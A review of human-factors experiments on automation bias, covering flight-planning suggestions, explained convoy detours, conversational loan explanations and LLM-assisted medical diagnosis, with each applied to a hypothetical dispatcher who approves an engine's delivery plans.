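In a few experiments, people used software that proposed a route or helped them assign missiles to missions, and they had to decide what to do. These tasks are much closer to the dispatcher's job than diagnosing a faulty oxygen valve or checking emissions figures. All the experiments predate today's kind of language model. The tools had maps, menus and short standard messages, so the results show how a recommended plan affects people's judgement without fluent prose around it.

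### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how pilots reroute a plane in flight. The 30 volunteers came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They worked with two screens. One showed a map with the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead, and the other let them compare the time and fuel needed for up to four routes.

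The researchers randomly gave each pilot one of three versions of the software, with ten pilots per version:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel use and arrival time.
- In the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
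- The automatic version had the same tools, but each case began with a suggested route already on the screen. The computer had searched for a route with no turbulence and no rain.

All the pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order. Those with the automatic version knew they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

| Pilots who chose each route, out of 10 | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
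|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 2: north, the efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Flight 3: the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight 4: north, faster but nearer the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the one with a deliberately poor suggestion. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some were too tall for the plane to fly over. The suggested route went east, between two severe storms that could have merged. A route further west was better, although it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes.

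The suggestion was poor partly because the computer searched as if the forecast were certain. The clinic model also treats delivery times as certain. The strict limits contributed too, since the same program suggested the western route when light turbulence and light rain were allowed. A language front end could cause the same problem by turning "avoid turbulence" into a hard constraint. The engine would then return a plan that met the request exactly but was more dangerous than one that allowed a little turbulence.

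Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who sketched. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is accurate, but the difference is only three pilots. If five of the 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still have split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

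The result is therefore suggestive at best, though it fits findings on other tools. The pilots with the automatic version had also seen two reasonable suggestions before the poor one, much as the students had seen a run of correct diagnoses before they followed a wrong one.

### When the suggestion helped

On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and pilots could pass it to the north or the south. The storm looked smaller in the south, but the southern routes had headwinds, used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north, while four of the ten who could only sketch their own routes went south. The difference was barely statistically significant. Three of the pilots who could only sketch routes had never opened the wind map.

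Sketching had drawbacks on the San Antonio flight too. Two pilots each made six attempts at a route before settling on one, and another went all the way around the storms to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route. A company that removed suggestions to avoid the occasional bad one would have to accept more of these inefficient plans.

Four more pilots chose the efficient direction to Joliet with the automatic version than with sketching, and three more chose the poor route to San Antonio. If the company only counted good choices, the automatic version would look slightly better, even though the good suggestion saved about eight minutes and the poor one sent a plane between severe storms.

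The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had no single right route. Going north around an isolated storm saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Ten of the 30 pilots went south for the extra safety. Slightly more pilots went north with the automatic version, but the difference was not significant. An engine can calculate the extra fuel, but someone has to decide whether the added safety justifies using it. Layton and colleagues conclude that pilots should be able to create and compare their own routes even when the computer suggests one.

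### What sketching made pilots notice

The first flight shows most clearly how the versions changed pilots' thinking. All 30 pilots went north around a storm between Portland and Northbrook, near Chicago. Most of those who could get a route from the computer took its suggestion, which passed fairly close to the storm. Six of the ten sketchers chose a wider path. All of these routes were reasonable, so the sketchers' reasons for keeping farther away are more interesting than the choice itself.

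Layton and colleagues had asked the pilots to think aloud. Sketchers had to build their route one leg at a time, and at one navigation point they had to choose between continuing past the storm and turning south towards the destination. To decide, they zoomed in on the map and saw that the southern leg ran close to the storm's predicted edge. Several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move further than forecast.

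Pilots with the other two versions had no reason to look at that leg separately. Eighteen of the 20 looked at the whole route on a map of the country and concluded it seemed fine. One asked the computer for a route, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it without mentioning that the forecast might be wrong. Everyone had the forecast, but drawing the route led people to a decision where the forecast's uncertainty mattered.

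This is why Layton and colleagues object to explaining the results with the word "overreliance". They consider the label shallow and little help to a designer deciding what to change. The word fairly describes the outcome, but it doesn't explain how a pilot came to accept a poor suggestion.

The San Antonio flight supports their objection, because the pilots with the automatic version did not accept the suggestion blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots with the request version. Several tried the western route and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They had no other plausible route in mind, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without considering how the storms around it might develop. One of them later said he preferred the western route to the one he had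 chosen.

A dispatcher could make the same mistake with the clinics. They might consider serving A and D, notice that this scores one point less than the engine's plan, and go back to A, B and C without asking how a delay would affect that plan. A record of the session would show that they had compared two plans, even though they had looked for faults in only one.

Making people do more of the work does not reliably prevent this. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route built it himself, picking each point to avoid the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that less automation leads to better decisions by keeping people involved.

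The researchers admit they made a similar mistake. They had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't realise before the experiment that this would matter on the first flight. They had reviewed the computer's route for that flight in much the same way as the pilots who accepted it.

### Seeing the recommendation first

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reported results for 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, again with three designs of a flight-planning tool. A brittle system works well in the situations its designers prepared for but can fail badly in others. The designers may not have anticipated a situation, or may have knowingly simplified the model to save time or money. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision.

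Smith found that a recommendation can weaken this safeguard if it appears early, while people are still working out the problem. An early recommendation affected both how they assessed the situation and how they compared the alternatives. A poor recommendation could strongly bias them towards a poor decision.

The effect on how people assess the situation is especially worrying for oversight. A dispatcher who looks at the day's deliveries before seeing a plan might start by asking how late the truck usually runs, while one who sees "A, B and C" first may only ask whether anything is wrong with that selection. The second dispatcher is less likely to notice what the formal model leaves out, because they started from a plan based on that model.

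Suppose, for illustration, that an engine recommends a poor plan one time in 20. If approvers catch four out of five of these, one plan in 100 is poor and goes ahead. If seeing the recommendation first means they catch only two out of five, that rises to three in 100, even though the engine is no worse and a person still approves every plan. One possible remedy is for approvers to make their own judgement before they see the recommendation.

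### Planning in a hurry

People may also use automation differently when they are short of time. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested this by having participants act as missile strike planners. They had to match the available missiles to a set of missions and could use automation to help. Towards the end of the session, the researchers changed the timing requirements to put participants under time pressure.

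Participants used the automation significantly more often under pressure, as predicted, but their problem-solving strategies showed no statistically significant change. They may have kept the same general approach and had the computer do more of the steps, or the study may have missed a real change in strategy.

Neither result shows that time pressure caused over-reliance. Asking for more help when there is more to do can be sensible, and the number of requests does not show whether people accepted bad matches. The pathologists' results under a time limit were also mixed.

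Heavy use of a planning front end on a busy morning is therefore not in itself a warning sign. The organisation would need to know whether approvers were still rejecting bad plans at the same rate.

### Giving a reason with the advice

Critics and supporters of language front ends disagree about whether explaining a recommendation makes people think harder. Wright, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on this question for the US Army Research Laboratory (*Agent Reasoning Transparency*, 2017). Each experiment had 60 participants, recruited through the University of Central Florida.

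Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and six of them were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from map symbols and their commander's messages, some of which reported that a hazard had cleared.

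Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions about the situation. Wright and colleagues cite research by Cummings (2004) in which interruptions from a second task made people worse at their main one. But the simulation paused while participants decided on a detour, so they had time to think.

Each experiment divided participants into three groups of 20. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a reason, such as "due to Potential IED", meaning a roadside bomb. The last group saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago the report had come in.

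The experiments differed in how much participants knew about the detour. In the first, the map showed hazards only on the original route, although participants knew the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map also showed hazards on the detour. The reasons were also longer, listing each hazard on both routes and whether RoboLeader had given it high, medium or low weight.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
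|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| Average time to respond to a wrong suggestion | 7.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 83% | 85% | 75% |
| Right suggestions rejected | 31% | 32% | 26% |
| Average time to respond to a wrong suggestion | 11.1 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |

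In the first experiment, people who saw short reasons for the suggestions rejected many more of the wrong ones than people who saw no reasons, but not many more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. They were no slower, even though they had slightly more to read. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion were in the group that saw no reasons.

The reason probably helped because it showed people which fact to check. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of a possible bomb, and the commander had just reported that the bomb was gone, the mistake was fairly obvious. Reasons could help in the same way with the clinics. A dispatcher who had heard on the radio that the road was closed would notice the error in "The truck can serve B because the road is open," but not in "This is the best available plan."

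The people who saw only the short reason used RoboLeader best but gave it worse ratings. They found it significantly less usable than either of the other groups did, and trusted it significantly less than those who also saw the age of the report did. Wright and colleagues suggest that this group had become more critical of its advice. A company that chose the version users liked most could therefore pick one that leads to worse decisions.

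### Why extra detail undid the gain

Adding the age of the report removed most of the improvement in the first experiment. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* that some access to the program's reasoning reduced automation bias, while more access increased it again. The evidence for a rule based on this conclusion, that explanations should be moderate in length, is weaker than the first experiment suggests.

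The extra information was only the number of hours since the report. The researchers hoped it would make people question the quality of the evidence, but did not tell participants how to use it. Someone who saw a four-hour-old report of a bomb might reasonably have thought it out of date, or might have assumed the bomb was still there. The problem may have been the ambiguity of the information rather than the amount.

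The second experiment is also evidence against a simple limit on the length of reasons. Its ordinary reasons were longer than the most detailed ones in the first experiment, yet people who saw them rejected 85% of the wrong suggestions. Those who also saw the ages of the reports rejected 75%. This was a drop, as before, but the differences between the three groups were not significant. The two experiments also aren't cleanly comparable, because people in the second had more information on the map.

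Participants in the first experiment may have made mistakes for different reasons. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) examined where people looked and concluded that those given no explanation were probably complacent, while those given the most detail were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. If so, a warning to pay attention might help the first group but not the second.

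But the evidence for overload is mixed. In the first experiment, the group shown the age of the report described less time pressure and frustration than the group shown only a reason, and overall workload did not differ significantly between groups. Response times are also inconclusive, because people can answer quickly when they are careless or when the answer is easy.

### Rejecting more advice of every kind

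In the second experiment, people who were given no reasons for the suggestions rejected 83% of the wrong ones, up from 46% in the first experiment. They also rejected 31% of the right ones, up from 7%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more suggestions in general. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that people need no explanation if they have enough information about both routes.

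Wright and colleagues point to a likely cause. In the second experiment, the map showed one hazard symbol on the planned route and two on the detour, which gave people more reasons to reject the recommendation. In the first experiment, the map showed no symbols for hazards on the detour. The comparison between the experiments is therefore partly between having some information about the alternative and having none.

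This lowered total scores. Participants averaged a little over 13 correct decisions in the second experiment, compared with between 14 and 16 in the first, depending on the group. Someone who accepted all 18 suggestions would have been right 12 times. A company that measured only how many bad plans its approvers stopped would prefer the second arrangement, even though they would also send back nearly a third of the good plans.

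Information about alternatives can still be useful, but this suggests that a planning tool should present it evenly. A dispatcher who sees two drawbacks of the engine's plan and only one of the alternative may choose the alternative just because fewer drawbacks are listed for it. A front end that lists three drawbacks of every alternative and none of the engine's plan could push the dispatcher just as strongly toward the engine's plan.

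### From maps to chat

A chat front end can work like any of the three flight-planning versions. If it opens with a finished plan, it resembles the automatic version. If it waits for the dispatcher to state some constraints and then returns a plan, it resembles the request version. If it lets the dispatcher add one clinic at a time and reports the hours left after each choice, it is closer to the sketching version. The findings about what people see first should carry over fairly well to chat, because a recommendation can become the starting point for someone's thinking whether it is drawn on a map or written in a sentence.

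The benefit of a short reason may also carry over to natural-language front ends, but only if the reason is the real one. RoboLeader's messages had a fixed format and named the hazard behind each suggestion. A language model can write an equally specific-sounding reason without running the planning engine. One, for example, invented a prerequisite problem for a student's course. An approver given a reason like that would check the wrong fact.

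This evidence comes from a visual tool, so it is harder to apply to a chat front end. The pilots who accepted the poor eastern route could see the storms on either side of it, while someone reading "the eastern route avoids all forecast turbulence" would have even less to alert them. But a pilot with a chat front end could ask what would happen if the storms moved 30 miles, and a planning engine could test the route against that change. The flight-planning tool let pilots try different routes and limits, but not ask it open questions in their own words.

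With a good planning engine, people would probably catch a smaller share of errors than they did in these studies. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so participants were regularly reminded to stay alert, and the pilots knew they were taking part in a study. A dispatcher whose engine produces one bad plan in 50 would have much less practice at rejecting its advice. The convoy participants were also mostly young adults with about an hour and a half of training, although some of the pilots missed errors despite their long experience.

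The San Antonio flight would make a good basis for a direct test. Researchers could give experienced dispatchers the same weather and the same flawed engine through three chat front ends. One would open with the eastern route, one would wait for a request, and one would ask the dispatcher to choose each leg. With a few hundred participants instead of 30, they could find out whether the three extra pilots chose the eastern route because of a real effect or by chance.

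## What fluent prose and dialogue do to users' judgement

The pilots flying to San Antonio worked from maps, and RoboLeader's messages had a fixed format. A language front end would have given both groups polished paragraphs and answered their questions. Critics think this makes people defer even more, because a well-written answer seems correct and complete. Experiments support parts of that argument quite well, but they have tested the claim about good writing the least.

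### From an easy read to a bad approval

Suppose the road to clinic B is closed, but the closure isn't in the engine's data. The engine's raw output is "*a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 1, *d* = 0, objective 12". The front end turns this into "The truck will serve A, B and C today, which makes full use of the shift. D needs four hours, so it is a good candidate for tomorrow." Both versions contain the same mistake, but the prose reads as if someone has already thought the plan through, while the raw output obviously still needs interpreting.

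The critics say that people take the ease of reading fluent text as a sign that it is correct and feel they understand the plan, so they check less and ask fewer questions.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychology research suggesting that people who don't engage deeply with an explanation rely on cues such as its fluency. People also tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues think this preference has probably taught language models to explain themselves at length, because developers often train the models on human ratings of their answers.

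The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the classic work by Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. It also cites research by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

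Even an accurate explanation can lead people to overestimate how well they understand it. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research showing that a scientifically correct video can have this effect on learners. It also cites a comparison of text and video that found no difference in how well learners thought they understood, so the problem may not be specific to prose.

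The dispatcher could test their understanding by predicting what would happen if the shift were an hour shorter. The engine would switch to A and D, but someone who had only read the summary might guess that the truck would skip C, the clinic with the lowest priority.

### Loan decisions with five interfaces

The most direct evidence about dialogue comes from a study of loan decisions, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025; "XAI" is short for explainable AI). Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They saw eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and gave a first answer on their own. They then saw an AI system's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

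The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of about 61. One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction and a chart of the facts that mattered most.

Two more groups got the same kinds of explanation from a scripted chatbot, choosing their questions from buttons and menus. For one of these groups, the chatbot also steered people back to the three facts they had relied on for their first answer. The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which chose suitable explanations and described the results in prose.

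| | Prediction alone | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with steering | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer against wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong answer to right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Final answers that agreed with the prediction | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
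| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time for the study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 45 minutes | 62 minutes |

When the advice was wrong, all four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the first group at keeping a right answer. The language-model group was also significantly worse at this than the dashboard group. Accuracy did not differ significantly, partly because people with explanations also tended to accept more of the right advice. Copying the prediction every time would have scored 70%, better than any group's average.

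More than half of the total drop in self-reliance, from 0.57 to 0.29, came with the dashboard, which had no dialogue. Comparing the scripted chats with the language-model agent comes closest to isolating the effect of fluent language, and those differences were not statistically significant. The results therefore show that interactive explanations can make people defer more, but only suggest that a language model adds to the effect.

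He and colleagues think the illusion of explanatory depth is the likely cause, but they did not measure it directly. Some of their results fit this explanation. People who felt they understood the system better, or trusted it more, tended to over-rely on it more. The language-model group was also significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying the facts that had most influenced the predictions.

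But the language-model group reported no more trust than the other groups with explanations, and if anything slightly less, which counts somewhat against the idea that polished conversation gains people's trust. Fatigue is another possible cause, since this group took almost three times as long as the group with no explanations. Some of that time was probably spent waiting, because each applicant required about 13 calls to the language model.

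The sessions were long, and people in the chat groups had to look at two or more kinds of explanation for each applicant, so they were unlike an approver who reads three sentences and clicks "approve". They still abandoned most of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

The researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistration (the plan filed before collecting data), so its results are more exploratory than the rest. Each person also saw only about three wrong predictions, which makes individual scores rough. The task was a yes-or-no judgement about a stranger's credit, made mostly by people with no background in machine learning, whereas a dispatcher knows the roads and the clinics and can phone a driver.

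### Adding a paragraph to the same advice

The five loan interfaces differed in several ways, not only in their prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of prose in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In their study, 320 online participants judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only these, and the rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction for a given case was the same in all four groups.

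People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had become worse at telling good predictions from bad ones, because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

Reliance levelled off as the text became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to keep rising. People may have been unconvinced by the explanations written to be extremely persuasive, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. This is not very reassuring for planning tools, because a sensible front end would use the neutral style that did increase reliance.

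This experiment is probably the closest test of the critics' argument, because it kept the advice the same and added only prose. But participants learned after every judgement whether they had been right, while people who approve plans often don't.

### Explanations that end the questioning

Kim and colleagues, a team from Princeton University and Microsoft, found that a satisfying explanation may make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions.

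Researchers gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose responses they had prepared with real AI tools. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
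|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Rating of the justification for a right answer, out of 7 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Rating of the justification for a wrong answer, out of 7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When no sources were given, people rated explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so their impression of an explanation's quality did not help them spot errors.

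The last row is especially relevant to planning. After a wrong answer with no explanation, about two-thirds of people said they would ask a follow-up question, but only 28% said so when the wrong answer came with an explanation. People were therefore less inclined to ask when a question might have helped, though some of the drop is reasonable because an explanation may already answer what they would have asked. Participants only reported what they would do and could not actually question Theta.

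Explanations can still be worth having. In this experiment, they raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 5 when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations would increase overall accuracy for any assistant that was right more than about 30% of the time. If a planning engine recommended a good plan 49 times out of 50, explanations would raise approvers' accuracy by nearly the full 11 points, but approvers would also accept a slightly larger share of the bad plans. That trade-off may be acceptable in parcel delivery but not in emergency medicine.

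The effect could be smaller for experienced approvers. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the explanation against. This also explains why they accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they had no other information.

In another small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Correct explanations can teach people something, but to assess the effect on oversight, researchers also need to report what happens when the explanations are wrong.

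Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the Theta experiment contradicted themselves. The response about Brazil, for example, said "yes", then gave populations of roughly 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was wrong but consistent. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the questions may explain part of the difference. If contradictions do help people notice errors, language models could become harder to oversee as they get better at writing consistent text, unless they also make fewer mistakes.

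### Sources can expose an error or support it

In the same experiment, providing sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them had a fair chance of finding Theta's error.

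Sources are less helpful when they appear to support a mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer to each, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with it, and could then change their own answer.

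The tool raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But their resistance to wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported it. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they found no support for the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it.

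These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support. A physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may also have been more inclined to read the source as supporting it. Following the sources was also sensible on the whole, since the model was right 93% of the time when a majority of raters saw support for its answer, compared with 66% when they did not.

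In planning, the source for a claim would often be the engine's output or the data behind it. A front end might display the claim that the truck can reach clinic B by 11:00, with a link to a table of travel times. If nobody has updated the table since the road closed, it will still match the plan when a dispatcher checks it. The driver's radio message would be a better check because it doesn't depend on the same data.

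### Plausible stories about bad data

A language model can write a plausible account of figures that make no sense. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied this using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. One program made the forecasts, another calculated how much each input had contributed to them, and a language model turned the results into a short narrative.

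The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers and made all 2,730 judgements in the study. The results are therefore weak evidence about people, though they are directly relevant to an organisation that has one AI system review another's summaries.

In one task, the judges estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 45% of the time with the figures alone, 48% with a narrative added, and 46% with a placebo, which was a narrative written about a different week. The difference between 45% and 48% was not significant. The judges' average confidence, out of 5, was 3.81 with the figures alone, 3.95 with the real narrative, and 3.90 with the placebo. These differences in confidence are tiny, but the judges seemed to respond more to the presence of a narrative than to what it said.

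The researchers then falsified the inputs so that past electricity use looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The judges had to say whether each resulting forecast was reliable. They recognised 30% of the bad forecasts from the figures alone, but only 15% when they also had a narrative. The narratives described the false inputs accurately without pointing out that they were odd.

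A planning front end could also make an error in the formal model sound like a fact. If someone had entered clinic D's job as 14 hours instead of four, the front end might explain that "D is too long for today's shift". That explanation accurately describes the model but leaves out the mistyped number. A dispatcher who saw "D: 14 hours" in a list would be more likely to notice the error.

### When professionals receive wrong advice

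Training and professional experience do not reliably protect people from wrong advice. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

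Physicians given AI output with errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The errors affected only half the cases, so the averages probably understate the harm in those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done on their own.

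NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT and calls the danger a "fluency trap". The trial doesn't show that fluency misled physicians, because both groups received ChatGPT's recommendations and the recommendations differed only in their errors. Physicians might have followed the same errors in a bare list of diagnoses.

Other research shows that bare advice can mislead experts badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

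When the machine suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The advice was only a category, so people can defer to a machine even when it doesn't write fluent prose, though such prose could still make the problem worse.

The same review calls it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no studies that had tested this directly. A direct test would present the same wrong advice in both fluent and clumsy wording, with the facts and length held constant. Marusich and colleagues came fairly close by varying how persuasive the text was, and the most persuasive version did not produce the most deference.

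Explanations in other forms have not solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Some evidence from everyday medical work is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments.

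This suggests that deference in an experiment may not carry over to a clinic where doctors examine their own patients. But the comparison measured whether the notes looked different, not whether the physicians caught errors. If the chatbot's assessments usually matched what a physician would have written, copying them would barely change the notes.

### When the advice is a plan

In one study of planning, users cared more about whether the plans were correct than about whether they came with an explanation. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carried balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional engine that was always right. Others came from GPT-4o, used as the planner itself, and half of these were wrong.

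Before learning whether a plan was right, participants rated their trust in the conventional engine at 5.7 out of 7 on average and in GPT-4o at 4.0. Adding explanations to GPT-4o's plans did not significantly change their trust. This counts against a simple version of the fluency argument, that any reasonable-sounding explanation increases trust. However, participants gave some of the ratings after feedback on an earlier plan from the same planner, so they didn't have to work out for themselves which planner was better.

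Participants judged plans more accurately with explanations, correctly accepting or rejecting an average of 1.76 out of two plans, compared with 1.52 without. This improvement was almost guaranteed, because each explanation told participants before they decided whether the plan was right and, if it was wrong, what the mistake was. Those judging without explanations had to decide before they learned the answer. It is more surprising that people still misjudged about 12% of the plans after reading the correct verdict.

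Chen and colleagues also let participants choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite its plan. Average trust was higher than with the unrevised plans, at 4.5 compared with 3.9, but participants judged fewer plans correctly, averaging 1.38 out of two. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan had been corrected. A dispatcher who has spent ten minutes adjusting a plan in chat could easily assume the same.

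A larger study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), also found that involvement did not bring people's trust in an agent into line with how well it had done, possibly because its wrong plans looked plausible. In the study, 248 people used a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card, and could help fix flawed plans and errors in carrying them out. Their help improved the results in some tasks but sometimes made the plan worse. It also took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

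A language model wrote the plans in both of these studies. Fouilhé and colleagues tested a chat front end to a planning engine against a menu, but included no deliberately wrong plans. None of these experiments compares a chat front end with the same engine's raw output when the plan is wrong.

That comparison would need at least one more group. Novices with only raw output might approve a bad plan because they can't read it, while those with a chat front end might approve it because they think they understand it. Researchers could separate these causes by giving another group a plain table of stops, times and unused hours. If the table group caught more bad plans than the chat group, the critics would have good evidence that prose itself was part of the problem. If the chat group did better by asking questions, that would support the case for chat front ends.

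## Designs that make users judge before they accept

A recommendation without an explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, and adding an explanation can make this more likely. Some researchers have therefore changed what people must do before they can accept the advice, without changing the advice itself. This approach is called cognitive forcing. A dispatcher might have to choose clinics before seeing the engine's plan, or answer a question about the plan before the "approve" button works. In experiments, such designs have prevented some errors but seldom made people more accurate overall.

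### Deciding first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with online participants. They looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise. The analysis covered 199 people.

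| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient on meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system, out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse when the advice was wrong than people who had no advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, and since the advice was wrong for only a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that people using the forcing designs did roughly five points worse when the advice was right. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

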